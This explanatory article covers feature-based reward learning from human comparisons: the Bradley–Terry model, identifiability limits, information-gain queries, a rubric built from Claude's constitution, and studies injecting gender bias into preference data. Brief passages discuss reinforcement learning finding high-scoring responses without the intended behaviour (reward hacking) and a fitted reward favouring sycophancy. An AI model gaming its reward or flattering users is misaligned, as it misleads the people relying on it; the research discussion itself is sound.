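# Learning rewards from human feedback as weighted features: benefits and assumptions

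## Rewards written as weighted sums of features

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning that estimates what a person wants from an AI system and expresses the estimate as a number, called a reward. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error, needs this number because the system tries something, receives a reward, and shifts towards behaviour that earns more. The rules of a board game determine the reward, but no rules do so for most of what people want from a machine. Either an engineer writes the reward by hand or a learning method infers it from what people do and choose. Learning from people's judgements of the system's own outputs is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and companies have used it to train chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

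Writing a reward by hand is hard. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the example of highway driving. A driver keeps a safe distance, stays away from the kerb and from pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane, and tries not to change lanes too often. Although both could drive, they did not believe they could confidently specify how to weigh these goals against each other. Engineers they had spoken to adjusted the reward by hand until the behaviour looked right. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made the same point with a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. A simple reward that roughly captures the task will often produce behaviour that scores well but does not satisfy the person who wrote the reward.

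Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, give three reasons why people may be unable to report a reward directly as a number. They may see only part of what the system did. They may lack the skill to judge what they do see, as when the output is a mathematical proof beyond their competence. Even someone who saw everything correctly might not know how much each aspect matters to them well enough to calculate a number. Comparisons are easier to give, because most people can say which of two answers they prefer without being able to say by how much. A learning method can then use many such choices to infer a reward that would explain them.

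### Features, strengths and weights

Some of these methods write the reward over a list of properties that people can name. A *feature* is one such property: something about an AI output or behaviour that matters to its value, such as correctness. The list is the *feature set*. The *feature strength* is the degree to which a feature is really present in a given output, and the *weight* is how much one unit of the feature adds to the reward or takes from it. The value of an output $x$ is then the weighted sum

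$$V(x) = w_1 f_1(x) + w_2 f_2(x) + \dots + w_n f_n(x),$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$ in $x$ and $w_i$ is its weight. A property the person dislikes has a negative weight.

Suppose a person compares two answers from a chatbot, and the feature set consists of correctness, brevity and assertive tone, each scored from 0 to 1. The person's weights are (2, 1, 0), so correctness counts twice as much as brevity and tone does not count. Answer A is mostly correct, rather long and mild in tone. Answer B is less correct, shorter and as assertive as possible.

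| Feature | Weight | Strength in A | Strength in B | Adds to A | Adds to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Brevity | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Assertive tone | 0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Value | | | | 2.0 | 1.8 |

The weights determine how much of one feature a person would trade for another. This person would give up 0.1 of correctness for 0.2 of brevity and be no worse off. The weights also depend on the features' units. If brevity ran from 0 to 100, the same person would have a brevity weight of 0.01, and anyone reading only the weights would conclude that brevity hardly mattered. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore rescale every score to a common mean and spread before inferring a user's weights over as many as 29 scored dimensions.

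The same sum covers behaviour that unfolds over time. In the driving simulation of Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, a program computes four features at every moment (staying in lane, keeping speed, heading and collision avoidance) and adds them up over the whole trajectory, meaning the sequence of states the car passes through. Since the weights stay the same from one moment to the next, it makes no difference whether one weights first and adds up afterwards or the other way round:

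$$V(s_0, \dots, s_k) = \sum_{t=0}^{k} w \cdot f(s_t) = w \cdot \sum_{t=0}^{k} f(s_t).$$

So a long drive reduces to four totals, and its value is their weighted sum. Abbeel and Ng do the same with a discount, which makes later moments count for less, and they average over the different ways a drive might go. They call these averages feature expectations.

Lang and Forré also allow features that belong to a whole sequence and need not be split into moments, such as the correctness of a proof. Ordinary reward functions are a special case of their formula, in which every possible step (a state, an action and the state that follows) is a separate feature, and its strength is the discounted number of times the step occurs. The weighted sum is therefore not much of a restriction in itself, since with enough features it can reproduce any ordinary reward function. The restriction comes from requiring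 a short list of features that people can read.

### From choices to weights

To get from choices to weights, a method needs a rule for how people choose. Nearly all of this work uses the *Bradley–Terry model*, which makes the chance of preferring A to B the logistic function of the difference in their values:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(V(A) - V(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

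If two answers have equal values, the person is equally likely to prefer either one, and the probability of preferring the better answer rises towards 1 as the gap in value widens. Christiano and colleagues compare this model to the Elo system in chess, where the gap in points between two players predicts how often the stronger one wins. Answers A and B differ by 0.2, so the person prefers A with probability about 0.55 and picks B about 45 times in 100, even though B is worse by the person's own weights. A gap of 2 would raise the probability of preferring A to 0.88.

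The learner runs this rule in reverse. The logarithm of the odds of choosing A equals the difference in value, and the difference in value is the sum of the weights times the differences in feature strength. For A and B that gives

$$0.3\,w_1 - 0.4\,w_2 - 0.8\,w_3 = 0.2,$$

one equation with three unknowns. Other pairs supply the rest. Suppose two answers differ only in correctness, by 0.5, and the person takes the more correct one 73% of the time. The log-odds are then 1.0, and the weight on correctness must be 1.0/0.5 = 2. If a gap of 0.5 in brevity alone produces a 62% preference, the weight on brevity is 1. If a gap in tone alone leaves the person at 50%, the weight on tone is 0.

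Real answers usually differ in several respects at once, and nobody judges the same pair often enough to give an exact percentage (telling 55% from a coin flip with any confidence takes about 400 repetitions). So the learner fits all the weights to all the choices together. It may find the weights that make the observed choices most probable or, as Shen and colleagues do, keep a probability distribution over possible weights and update it with every choice. Both methods produce *inferred weights*, which may not match the person's own.

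What can be learned from a person's choices depends on which pairs they compared. If the more correct answer in every pair was also the briefer one, by the same margin, only the sum of the two weights could be learned. A person with weights (1, 2, 0) would then choose each answer with the same probability as the person with (2, 1, 0). Shen and colleagues prove more generally that choices provide no direct information about combinations of weights along which the compared outputs never differed, however many such comparisons are made. The extreme case is a feature that is always equally present in both outputs. SAS's *The BCHOICE Procedure*, a manual page for statistical software that fits choice models, gives the example of commuters choosing between car and bus. A commuter's age is the same in either vehicle, so age can enter the model only if it changes how attractive one vehicle is relative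 to the other.

An added constant is one of two things that comparisons can't determine, however well someone picks the pairs. Adding 5 to the value of every answer leaves every difference unchanged, and therefore every choice probability too. Christiano and colleagues therefore shift their learned rewards to an average of zero, though any other average would work as well.

The other is the scale of the weights apart from the noise in the choices. A common extension of the model divides the difference in value by a *temperature* $T$, which is higher for people who choose more erratically:

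$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{V(A) - V(B)}{T}\right).$$

Someone with weights (4, 2, 0) and a temperature of 2 makes the same choices, with the same frequencies, as someone with weights (2, 1, 0) and a temperature of 1, so choices alone can't distinguish strong preferences applied carelessly from weaker preferences applied with care. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) shows that a labeller who gets a pair right 90% of the time at a temperature of 1 gets it right only 75% of the time at a temperature of 2, as if the two options were half as far apart in quality. The usual remedy is to fix the scale by convention, either by setting the temperature to 1, as in the example here, or by making the weights add up to 1, as Shen and colleagues do. Under their convention, the weights (2, 1, 0) with a temperature of 1 become roughly (0.67, 0.33, 0) with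 a temperature of one third.

Neither gap matters much for ranking answers, since the ranking depends only on the proportions between the weights. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test, which is that uncertainty about the reward does no harm as long as every reward that remains possible leads to the same outcome in the intended use. The scale does matter when combining the weights of several people, because a careless chooser's weights will come out too small.

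Skalse and colleagues also prove that noisy choices can reveal more than perfect ones. A person who never slipped would choose A over B every time, which would show only that A is better. Weights of (20, 1, 0) would explain those choices as well as (2, 1, 0). Choosing A only 55% of the time shows that A is better by a small amount. The researchers add that this depends heavily on the noise having precisely the assumed form, and on unlimited data.

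### Where the approach comes from

The weighted sum is much older than machine learning. Decision theorists working on multi-attribute utility used it to describe choices between options that differ in several ways, such as a job with higher pay and one with longer holidays.

In AI, inferring a reward from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning, after *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000). Four years later, Abbeel and Ng built on it with an algorithm that totals the features in an expert's behaviour and searches for behaviour with nearly the same totals. If the totals match, the value matches too, whatever the expert's weights are. This guarantees performance close to the expert's, but Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that the algorithm may never recover the true weights. Failing to recover them is fine for a car that only has to drive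 well, but not for someone who wants to read the weights to learn what the driver cares about.

Few people can demonstrate how a robot arm with many joints should move, or safely demonstrate an aggressive driving manoeuvre. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) instead asked people to compare two trajectories. Their system tries to generate pairs for which the person's answer will rule out as many candidate weights as possible. In a simulated driving task, it approached the desired reward faster than methods that did not choose their questions this way.

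In the same year, Christiano and colleagues did without a list of features. Their reward model is a neural network that reads the system's observations and actions directly, and they trained it on people's comparisons of video clips one to two seconds long. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, a behaviour for which nobody had a good hand-written reward. Developers later used this approach to train large chatbots. It spares designers from having to think of the right features in advance. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) gives the example of a robot that must attach a chair leg. If its programmers supplied the angle of the leg as a feature, the robot only has to learn that the angle matters. If they left it out, a fixed list of features hinders learning.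 The drawback of a neural reward is that people can't inspect the weight it gives to a feature such as correctness, because it has no separate weight for each feature.

Some work still uses named features. Shen and colleagues infer how much a user values each scored quality of radiology summaries, image captions and short stories, then use these weights to blend specialised models into one that suits that user. With 100 choices from each simulated user, the blended model beat a blend with equal weights in 91.7% of decided comparisons for radiology summaries, 77.1% for image captions and 64.3% for short stories.

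### The argument and its five premises

A theorem by Shen and colleagues gives conditions under which inferred weights can be read as what the person values. If choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with fixed weights over the scored features, and the compared outputs vary in enough ways, the estimate converges to those weights as data accumulate. If choices follow some other rule, the estimate still converges, under mild conditions, to the single set of weights that fits best, and the reported uncertainty shrinks just as before. A narrow margin of error is therefore no evidence that the assumptions hold, and collecting more of the same data will not correct for assumptions that fail.

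The argument is that, with enough varied comparisons, the inferred weights match how much the person values each feature, up to a common scale, if all of the following are true:

1. **The learner's feature scores measure what their names say.** Some program or model has to give answer A its 0.9 for correctness. If that scorer in fact responds to the number of sources an answer cites, then the weight of 2 is a weight on citations, whatever the label says. The premise applies equally to features that nobody wrote down beforehand, such as those from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's internal numbers as a few active features.

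2. **No feature that matters is missing.** The person might also care whether an answer is kind. Kindness would then be a *missing feature*: it affects the choices, but no weight on the list stands for it.

3. **Features add up with fixed weights.** A unit of brevity is worth 1 in every answer. It is worth as much in a wrong answer as in a right one, and as much in a reply about drug doses as in a reply about film trivia.

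4. **The person sees the features at their true strengths.** People choose according to *believed strengths*, the degree to which they think each feature is present. Here the premise requires the person to take B's correctness for the 0.6 it is, and not for 0.9 because B sounds so sure of itself. A scorer can be perfectly accurate while the person is mistaken, so good feature scores do not secure this premise.

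5. **Choices follow perceived value up to noise.** The person tends to pick whichever answer seems better to them, with slips that are common when the two seem close and rare when they seem far apart. A habit of picking the answer on the left would break this. So would a constant rate of careless clicks, which Christiano and colleagues allowed for by assuming that people respond at random 10% of the time. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, points to limited attention as well: a 50–50 split can mean that two outputs are equally good, or that the difference between them was large but took too much effort to notice.

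## What a readable feature set makes possible

Writing a reward over a short list of named features has two benefits. A short list leaves few weights to estimate, so a method needs fewer judgements from each person. Naming the features lets someone read the weights, object to one and change it. A reward can have either property without the other. Some methods compress a person's preferences into a few dozen numbers that nobody can interpret, while some rubrics, meaning lists of separately scored criteria that each serve as a feature, are readable but have more than 300 items.

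### Fewer weights, fewer questions

Suppose a person always chooses the answer they value more, and the learner already knows that tone doesn't matter and that correctness and brevity both count in an answer's favour. Choices don't depend on the scale of the weights, so the learner only has to find correctness's share of the total weight, which is between 0 and 1. Answer A from the earlier example is 0.3 more correct than B and 0.4 less brief. If the person prefers A, then 0.3 times the share of correctness must exceed 0.4 times the share of brevity, so the share of correctness is above 0.57. In another pair, one answer is 0.2 more correct and 0.6 less brief, and the person chooses the briefer one, so the share is below 0.75. These two choices rule out more than four fifths of the range, and the person's actual share, two thirds, is in the part that remains.

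With three weights, the possible directions form the surface of a sphere, and each choice between two options divides it along a plane through the centre. A choice gives at most one bit of information, which is enough to halve the possibilities. Locating one weight to within a hundredth of its range takes nearly seven bits. Fixing the scale leaves one fewer weight to learn, so at that precision a reward with three weights needs at least 14 comparisons, and one with 30 weights needs nearly 200.

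People sometimes make mistakes, so a choice makes some weights less probable but doesn't rule them out. The learner multiplies the probability of each candidate set of weights by the chance that someone with those weights would have made that choice, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

How much the learner gets from a comparison depends on the pair. Sadigh and colleagues chose each pair to rule out as many candidate weights as possible, a rule called *volume removal*, and proved a bound on the number of rounds it takes to converge. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) found that a pair of identical options gets the highest possible score under this rule, because the learner expects an even split, even though it would learn nothing from the answer. They argue that volume removal works in practice only because the search for the best-scoring pair usually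 gets stuck on some other pair first. Even when the options differ, they may differ too little. For example, a household robot learning how fast to move, anywhere from 0 to 10 metres per second, would ask whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1.

Bıyık and colleagues choose the question with the highest *information gain* instead:

$$\text{gain} = H(\text{choice}) - \mathbb{E}_{w}\big[H(\text{choice} \mid w)\big].$$

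Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit for a coin flip and 0 for a certain outcome. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about what the person will choose. The second is the uncertainty the person would have when choosing, averaged over the weights still possible. A good question is therefore one whose answer the learner can't predict but the person can give with confidence.

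Suppose the learner has narrowed the user's weights down to two equally likely candidates, (2, 1, 0) for someone who cares more about correctness and (1, 2, 0) for someone who cares more about brevity. It can show the user one of four pairs.

| First answer compared with the second | (2, 1, 0) picks the first | (1, 2, 0) picks the first | Learner's uncertainty | Person's uncertainty | Gain in bits |
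|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| More correct by 1, briefer by 1 | 95% | 95% | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0 |
| More correct by 0.5, less brief by 0.5 | 62% | 38% | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| More correct by 1, less brief by 1 | 73% | 27% | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.16 |

The pair in which one answer is better in both respects is easy to judge but, as before, doesn't help the learner distinguish these two users. Volume removal rates the other three pairs equally, because the learner expects an even split in each. Information gain favors the last pair. If the person chooses the more correct answer there, the probability of the weights (2, 1, 0) rises from 50% to 73%, and three such choices in a row would raise it to 95%. Even this question, the best of the four, yields only 0.16 bits, so the counts of 14 and 200 are far too low when choices are noisy.

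Bıyık and colleagues compared the two methods in four simulated environments, with 100 randomly drawn sets of weights. Information gain approached the true weights in fewer questions in all four. They then recruited 15 people for two of the simulations and 12 for a physical robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method, in random order and without knowing which was which. People found the information-gain questions easier. In the two simulations, the researchers also showed people the resulting behaviour, and they preferred what the robot had learned from the information-gain questions. With information gain, the robot can also stop asking when no remaining question would be useful enough to justify the effort of answering it.

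The approach is weakest in the second term of the formula, where the learner uses a model of the person to predict how confident they will be. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is only as good as this model. If the scores show a large gap in brevity that the person doesn't notice, the learner will mistake a hard question for an easy one and infer too much from the answer.

Naming features can also reduce the data a learner needs, because the learner can ask people about a named feature directly. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) proposes asking people which whole object they prefer and also which setting of a single feature they prefer, such as whether they like a zesty flavour. The paper also gives an example where feature questions don't help, in which someone prefers a football to a basketball but has no opinion about bounciness, colour or size separately.

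### Few dimensions without names

Except for that last kind of question, the saving depends on the number of weights, and the features don't need names. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) use this in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* to fit a reward model to individual users, because users disagree. If 51% of people prefer one answer to a subjective question and 49% prefer the other, a single reward for everyone leaves 49% dissatisfied every time.

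Here the reward is again a weighted sum, but a neural network produces the features. The researchers first train the network on comparisons from many raters, each labeled with the rater who made it. All raters share the features, but each has their own weights. For a new user, the researchers keep the features frozen and fit only the weights. Fitting them is ordinary logistic regression, which is well understood and needs little data.

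The researchers tested the model on simulated users, each of whom liked or disliked each of 13 measurable properties of a text, such as its length or its number of adverbs. They measured accuracy on 500 of the 8,192 possible users, none of whom were used in training. About 30 comparisons were enough to adapt the model well to a new user. With 10, it correctly predicted about 70% of the user's choices. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two large language models from 2024, did no better than chance when given the same 10 examples in their prompts.

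The few features must capture how people differ, and the network learns such features only if its training data identify who made each choice. When Barreto and colleagues took an ordinary reward model, trained without distinguishing between raters, and refitted only its last layer to each new user, it did no better than a model that didn't adapt. They also prove that part of the error can be reduced only by adding raters, however many choices the existing ones make. In a more realistic test, they replaced the simulated users with existing reward models, which reflect the averaged opinions of real people, and their method matched or beat the alternatives in most cases.

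The network never saw the 13 properties, and the version that handled varied tastes well had 32 features or more. Nothing in the training makes the first feature length and the second adverbs. A two-feature case shows why. Suppose the network learns one feature equal to correctness plus brevity and another equal to correctness minus brevity. A person whose weights on correctness and brevity are 2 and 1 then gets weights of 1.5 and 0.5, because

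$$1.5\,(c + b) + 0.5\,(c - b) = 2c + b.$$

Both versions give every answer the same value and predict the same choices, so no amount of preference data favours the readable one. Barreto and colleagues expect the linear form to make each feature's contribution easier to interpret, and suggest adding hand-made features such as safety or factuality alongside the learned ones. The hand-made features would be named from the start, but someone would still have to work out what the learned ones measure.

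*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) uses an even less readable representation. Its method trains a neural reward model on a first batch of comparisons and keeps only the main directions in which the network's parameters moved during training. It then tracks uncertainty along those few directions and uses it to choose questions. The method represents a person's preferences as a short list of numbers, each of which shifts a large part of the network at once.

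### A constitution turned into features

To edit a reward, someone has to know what each weight is a weight on. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, built a reward for this purpose from Claude's constitution, the document in which the company Anthropic sets out how its model Claude should behave. They had Claude Opus 4.7 break the text into single behaviours and write, for each one, a definition, a scoring scale with a description of every level, and notes for the grader. (Movva and colleagues take the opposite route in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, starting from preference data and looking for features to name.)

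Gaebler and colleagues then went through repeated rounds of trial grading and revision, and some of the revisions show what kind of features a weighted sum needs. They replaced an early item for political balance with two items, one for how fully a response develops liberal arguments and one for how fully it develops conservative arguments, because a response that argues both sides well differs from one that argues neither. They also score excessively harsh and excessively soft feedback separately. On a single scale from soft to harsh, the best feedback is somewhere in the middle, but a single weight can only favour one end or the other.

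Some behaviours can't be identified from a single response. For example, praise for a poem may be flattery or may be deserved. To score sycophancy, the grader therefore gets a new response to the same request with the user's opinion removed and judges how much the verdict changes. It scores discrimination the same way, by removing demographic details.

The finished rubric has 329 items, about 60% of which concern avoiding harm or being helpful. Many describe situations that rarely arose in the experiments, so their scores hardly varied and their weights could not have been estimated reliably. Gaebler and colleagues kept an active set of the 89 items whose scores varied enough in at least one experiment or that they intended to adjust.

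They estimated the weights separately for three open models: Google's Gemma 3 12B, Alibaba's Qwen3 14B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. Each model scored a pool of candidate responses on the 89 items. It was also given the full constitution and ranked the responses by how well they matched it, repeatedly choosing the best of those remaining. To about 800 rankings from each language model, the researchers fitted a Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model by treating a ranking as a series of choices. At each step, the chance of choosing a response is proportional to the exponential of its value.

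These weights summarise how a model such as Gemma applies Anthropic's constitution, and no human judgements went into them. Gaebler and colleagues note that one could estimate the weights from human preferences instead, but that would introduce a difficulty their experiments mostly avoid. In those experiments, the same model ranked the responses and scored their features, whereas a person may see a response quite differently from the program that scores it.

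Gaebler and colleagues checked the fitted rewards against existing neural reward models. On prompts where helpfulness conflicts with avoiding harm, the rewards for Gemma and Qwen agreed with the neural models about as well as the neural models agreed with each other. Agreement was weaker for GPT-OSS, with rank correlations of 0.35 to 0.45, and was generally weaker in the other experiments. The researchers don't treat close agreement as a goal, since neural reward models have biases of their own.

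### Changing one weight at a time

To test whether changing a weight changes behaviour, Gaebler and colleagues altered the reward, chose the highest-scoring response from a pool for each training prompt, and trained the model to imitate the chosen responses. They kept the prompts, pools and training procedure the same, so the trained models differed only in the reward used to choose the responses.

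For political lean, the altered reward was

$$V'(x) = V(x) + \frac{\beta}{2}\, s\, \big(f_{\text{conservative}}(x) - f_{\text{liberal}}(x)\big),$$

where the two features are the scores for conservative and liberal argument and $s$ is the standard deviation of the original reward among the candidates. Setting $\beta$ to 1 thus moves each of the two weights by half a standard deviation of the reward per scale point. The researchers varied $\beta$ from −3 to 3 and added the two extremes at which political lean decides every pick and the rest of the reward only breaks ties.

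They wrote no new guidelines and collected no new rankings. As $\beta$ rose, responses from all three models became more conservative, as rated by an AI judge on a scale from −3 (liberal) to +3 (conservative). The shift also appeared on seven topics absent from the training questions, including abortion and guns. The trained models covered a range comparable to that of existing open and commercial models, and Gemma and Qwen reached or passed both ends of the existing models' range.

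The researchers also raised the weights on four helpfulness items and tested the models on requests where the more helpful of two known responses was also the less safe one. All three models became more helpful and more harmful, again including on kinds of harm absent from training. On such requests, improving either helpfulness or safety almost inevitably reduces the other. Developers can use the weights to set the balance between them, which is hard to specify in a written constitution.

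The two adjustments interfered with each other only a little. Changing the political weights left harmfulness fairly stable. Raising the helpfulness weights made some models more liberal, most clearly a version of Gemma that the researchers had pushed strongly towards conservative answers. General knowledge scores stayed broadly level. On a test of following instructions, Gemma generally scored higher than its untrained version, while Qwen and GPT-OSS generally scored lower than theirs.

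Across all their experiments, Gaebler and colleagues directly adjusted only 8 of the rubric's 89 active items. They also trained the models *off-policy*, meaning that the models learned from responses written in advance and never searched for new ones that would score higher. Reinforcement learning does search for such responses, and it may find some that score highly without showing the intended behaviour. Gaebler and colleagues leave open how well their reward would work under reinforcement learning, which could also push a model towards bad behaviour that the rubric omits.

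### A weight with the wrong sign

Gemma's fitted weight on sycophancy was unexpectedly positive, so its reward favoured responses that shifted towards the user's opinion, although the constitution Gemma had applied explicitly discourages this. Qwen's weight was close to zero and GPT-OSS's was negative. A developer can see Gemma's tendency by reading the weights, but with a neural reward model would have to suspect it and design a test to find it.

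We can't tell the cause from the sign. Gemma may have ranked sycophantic responses higher because they were sycophantic, or because they shared some other quality that the other 88 items captured poorly. The correction works either way. The researchers subtracted a penalty for sycophancy and an equal one for "performative independence", the habit of going against whatever the user seems to want. Without the second penalty, a model could avoid the first by contradicting people.

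Gaebler and colleagues measured the effect by asking each model to rate the same piece of writing out of five twice, once after the user said they liked it and once after the user said they disliked it. A larger penalty substantially narrowed the gap between the two ratings in all three models. They had trained the models on poems and mathematical solutions, but the gap also narrowed for written arguments. At the stronger penalties, the gap was smaller than in any existing model they tested for comparison. It never closed completely, which they attribute partly to grading error. If the grader gives a sycophantic response too low a sycophancy score, that response can still be selected, however large the penalty. They suggest averaging several gradings.

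Such an edit replaces an inferred weight with a chosen one, so the inferred weight need not have matched what anyone valued, but the feature called sycophancy must measure sycophancy. A developer who wants to learn what people value, rather than overrule it, needs all five premises to hold. Even then, a strange weight on a named feature is useful because it gives the developer something to ask the judges about or explain to them.

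Gaebler and colleagues also tried a preventive version, refitting the reward so that desirable behaviours can't have negative weights and undesirable ones can't have positive weights. They left the two political items unconstrained. The rankings then determine how much each behaviour matters but not whether it is good or bad. The results were similar to those of the unconstrained fit. Where the rankings alone would give a weight the forbidden sign, as they did for sycophancy with Gemma, this rule will tend to leave the weight at zero, which removes the incentive but adds no penalty.

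### Restricting what a reward can respond to

A developer can only correct a bias after noticing it, but a named feature set also offers some protection against unnoticed biases, because the reward depends only on what its features measure. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) worked out how this happens in admissions to a master's programme in public policy.

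They took 1,112 real applications with the admissions officers' scores, which run from 4 to 20, and treated those scores as the truth. Then they added a bias, raising men's scores by $b$ points on average and lowering women's by as much. One set of models learned to predict the biased scores from text embeddings, the long lists of numbers with which a neural network summarises a document. To measure bias, the researchers rewrote each application in a male and a female version, changing names, pronouns and similar cues, and compared the predictions. In a simplified form, their result is

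$$\text{bias} = \text{bias}_0 + 2b \cdot d.$$

Here $\text{bias}_0$ is the gap that remains when a model learns from the original scores, and $d$ is how much the rewriting changes the probability, given only the features, that the applicant is a man. The injected bias affects the predictions only in proportion to $d$, which measures how well the features reveal gender.

Text embeddings reveal an applicant's gender almost completely. The researchers estimated $d$ at 0.91 and $\text{bias}_0$ at −0.67, a slight advantage for women that they attribute to relevant facts missing from the embeddings. With $b$ at 2.5, the formula gives a gap of nearly four points between two versions of the same application, and the measured gaps matched it almost exactly. If the programme had admitted the top 20% by predicted score, it would have admitted almost no women.

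Making names, pronouns and other markers neutral only partly hid applicants' gender. Given one application from a man and one from a woman, a model could tell which was which 99.6% of the time before the change and 81.2% of the time after it. The researchers therefore worked with the admissions staff to draw up a rubric of 396 measures that should count, from the clarity of the essays to grades in particular courses, and had a language model score every application on them. Changing a name barely changes these scores, so $d$ is close to zero, and the bias in the predictions was too. Models using the rubric predicted the original scores more accurately than models using embeddings did, but predicted the biased scores less accurately. Their advantage on the original scores is partly due to the study's design, because the officers whose scores counted as the truth had helped to write the rubric.

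This protection depends on what the features measure more than on how many there are. A list of 396 measures isn't short, and a summary of three numbers would transmit the bias in full if gender were one of them. Isley and colleagues point out that biased judgements can still distort the weights on legitimate features. If women more often have a background in public service, scores biased against women will make the weight on public service too low, and that weight will look reasonable to anyone reading the list. In the study's data, the gender balance of the admitted group stayed stable even under a strong injected bias, but Isley and colleagues don't claim that a rubric rules the problem out.

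Gaebler and colleagues ran a similar test on language models. A model had to recommend one of two jobs to a person, one from an occupation in which at least 90% of workers are women and one in which at most 10% are. The researchers reversed a growing share of the AI rankings of possible answers that went against the stereotype. This raised the share of preferences matching the stereotype from between 52% and 58% to 100%. They then fitted five neural reward models and the rubric reward to these preferences and trained language models on the responses that each reward selected.

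With the neural rewards, stereotyped recommendations rose substantially as the injected bias grew, and the effect spread to film recommendations, which were not part of the training. With the rubric reward, stereotyped recommendations changed little, with or without the rule on signs. The rubric has an item for treating people differently because of their demographic group but no item for which group benefits, so no weight can directly favour the stereotype. Weights on other items could still favour it indirectly if those items correlate with stereotyped answers.

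However, the comparison wasn't entirely even. The neural models were further trained on 400 job comparisons, any of which could be reversed. The rubric reward was fitted to 200 such comparisons and about 600 unaltered rankings from the other experiments, which helped keep its weights stable. Some of the difference may therefore come from the data rather than the features.

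## Where features come from and whether they match their names

The weight on a feature called "correctness" reflects the importance of correctness only if the feature's scores measure correctness. This is the first of the five premises, and how likely it is to hold depends largely on where the features come from. Designers can write the list themselves, a method can extract rules from preference data, or a network can find features that are named later. In all three cases, a language model usually does the scoring.

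### Lists written by designers

In a driving simulation, a program can compute a car's distance from the centre of its lane, so the score almost certainly matches its name. No such formula exists for whether a text is helpful or factual. Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, were among the first to use a language model to score such features. They listed 13 features, such as helpfulness, factuality and readability, and prompted the model for a number for each one. They rescaled each feature's scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, took the difference between the two responses' scores in each pair, and used these differences in a logistic regression to predict people's choices. This is the Bradley–Terry model, with the language model's scores as feature strengths.

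The resulting reward was more consistent than a neural one. When Go and colleagues fitted it twice, on separate sets of comparisons, the two versions agreed closely once each had more than about 500 comparisons, while neural reward models trained on the same data diverged. They also used each reward to pick the best of 16 responses, then had Claude 2, rather than people, compare the pick with a random response from the same batch. On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of judged conversations, the pick won 81% of the time with features scored by GPT-3.5, 74% with features scored by the smaller Flan-T5, and 59% with a neural reward.

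The weights depended on which model did the scoring. With GPT-3.5, the largest weights were on helpfulness (0.25), sufficient detail (0.24) and factuality (0.19). With Flan-T5, the largest was on "fail-to-consider-context" (0.42), followed by detail and factuality. Go and colleagues describe the order as generally consistent except for a few features. But the human choices were the same both times, so a weight that changes with the scoring model partly reflects that model.

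The positive sign of that 0.42 is also odd because, going by the feature's name, it means the reward favours responses that ignore the context. In the example scores that Go and colleagues print for GPT-3.5, a correct answer about the Mona Lisa gets 2.6 on this feature and a false one gets −0.2, so the scale most likely runs in the opposite direction from its label. This doesn't make the predictions worse, but it would mislead anyone who read the weights to find out what people value.

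A designer's list also contains only what the designer thought of. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) describes an automatic pipeline that finds features in the texts without using human preferences. Its features predicted preferences about as well as those of Go and colleagues when the two sets were the same size, and better when its set was larger.

### Rules learned from preference data

Other methods use people's choices to decide which features belong on the list. *AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that generate images. It starts with 256 pairs of images, each labelled with the preferred image. Given the prompt, both images and the label, Gemini 3 Flash generates an explanation of why a person would prefer that image, then turns the explanation into general rules. A smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, then checks every image against every rule, and the probability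 it assigns to the answer "yes" is the image's score on that rule.

To find the weights, Kao and colleagues fit a logistic regression with a penalty on the total size of the weights. In standard form, it minimises

$$\lambda \sum_j |w_j| + \sum_i \log\Big(1 + e^{-z_i \sum_j w_j \Delta s_{ij}}\Big),$$

where $\Delta s_{ij}$ is the difference between the two images' scores on rule $j$, and $z_i$ is 1 if the first image of pair $i$ won and −1 if it lost. The second term is small when the reward ranks the pairs as people did. The first charges for every bit of weight, so a rule that predicts little, or only repeats another rule, ends up with a weight of exactly zero. The method keeps at most 20 rules with positive weights. It then looks at pairs that the reward still ranks wrongly, asks Gemini what the current rules miss, adds the new rules and fits again, for ten rounds.

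The rules ranked 62.5% of pairs correctly on a benchmark of expert preferences, compared with 59.4% for HPSv3, a neural reward model trained on a large set of human preferences. HPSv3 did much better than the rules on test data from its own source, ranking 74.0% of pairs correctly compared with 63.9%.

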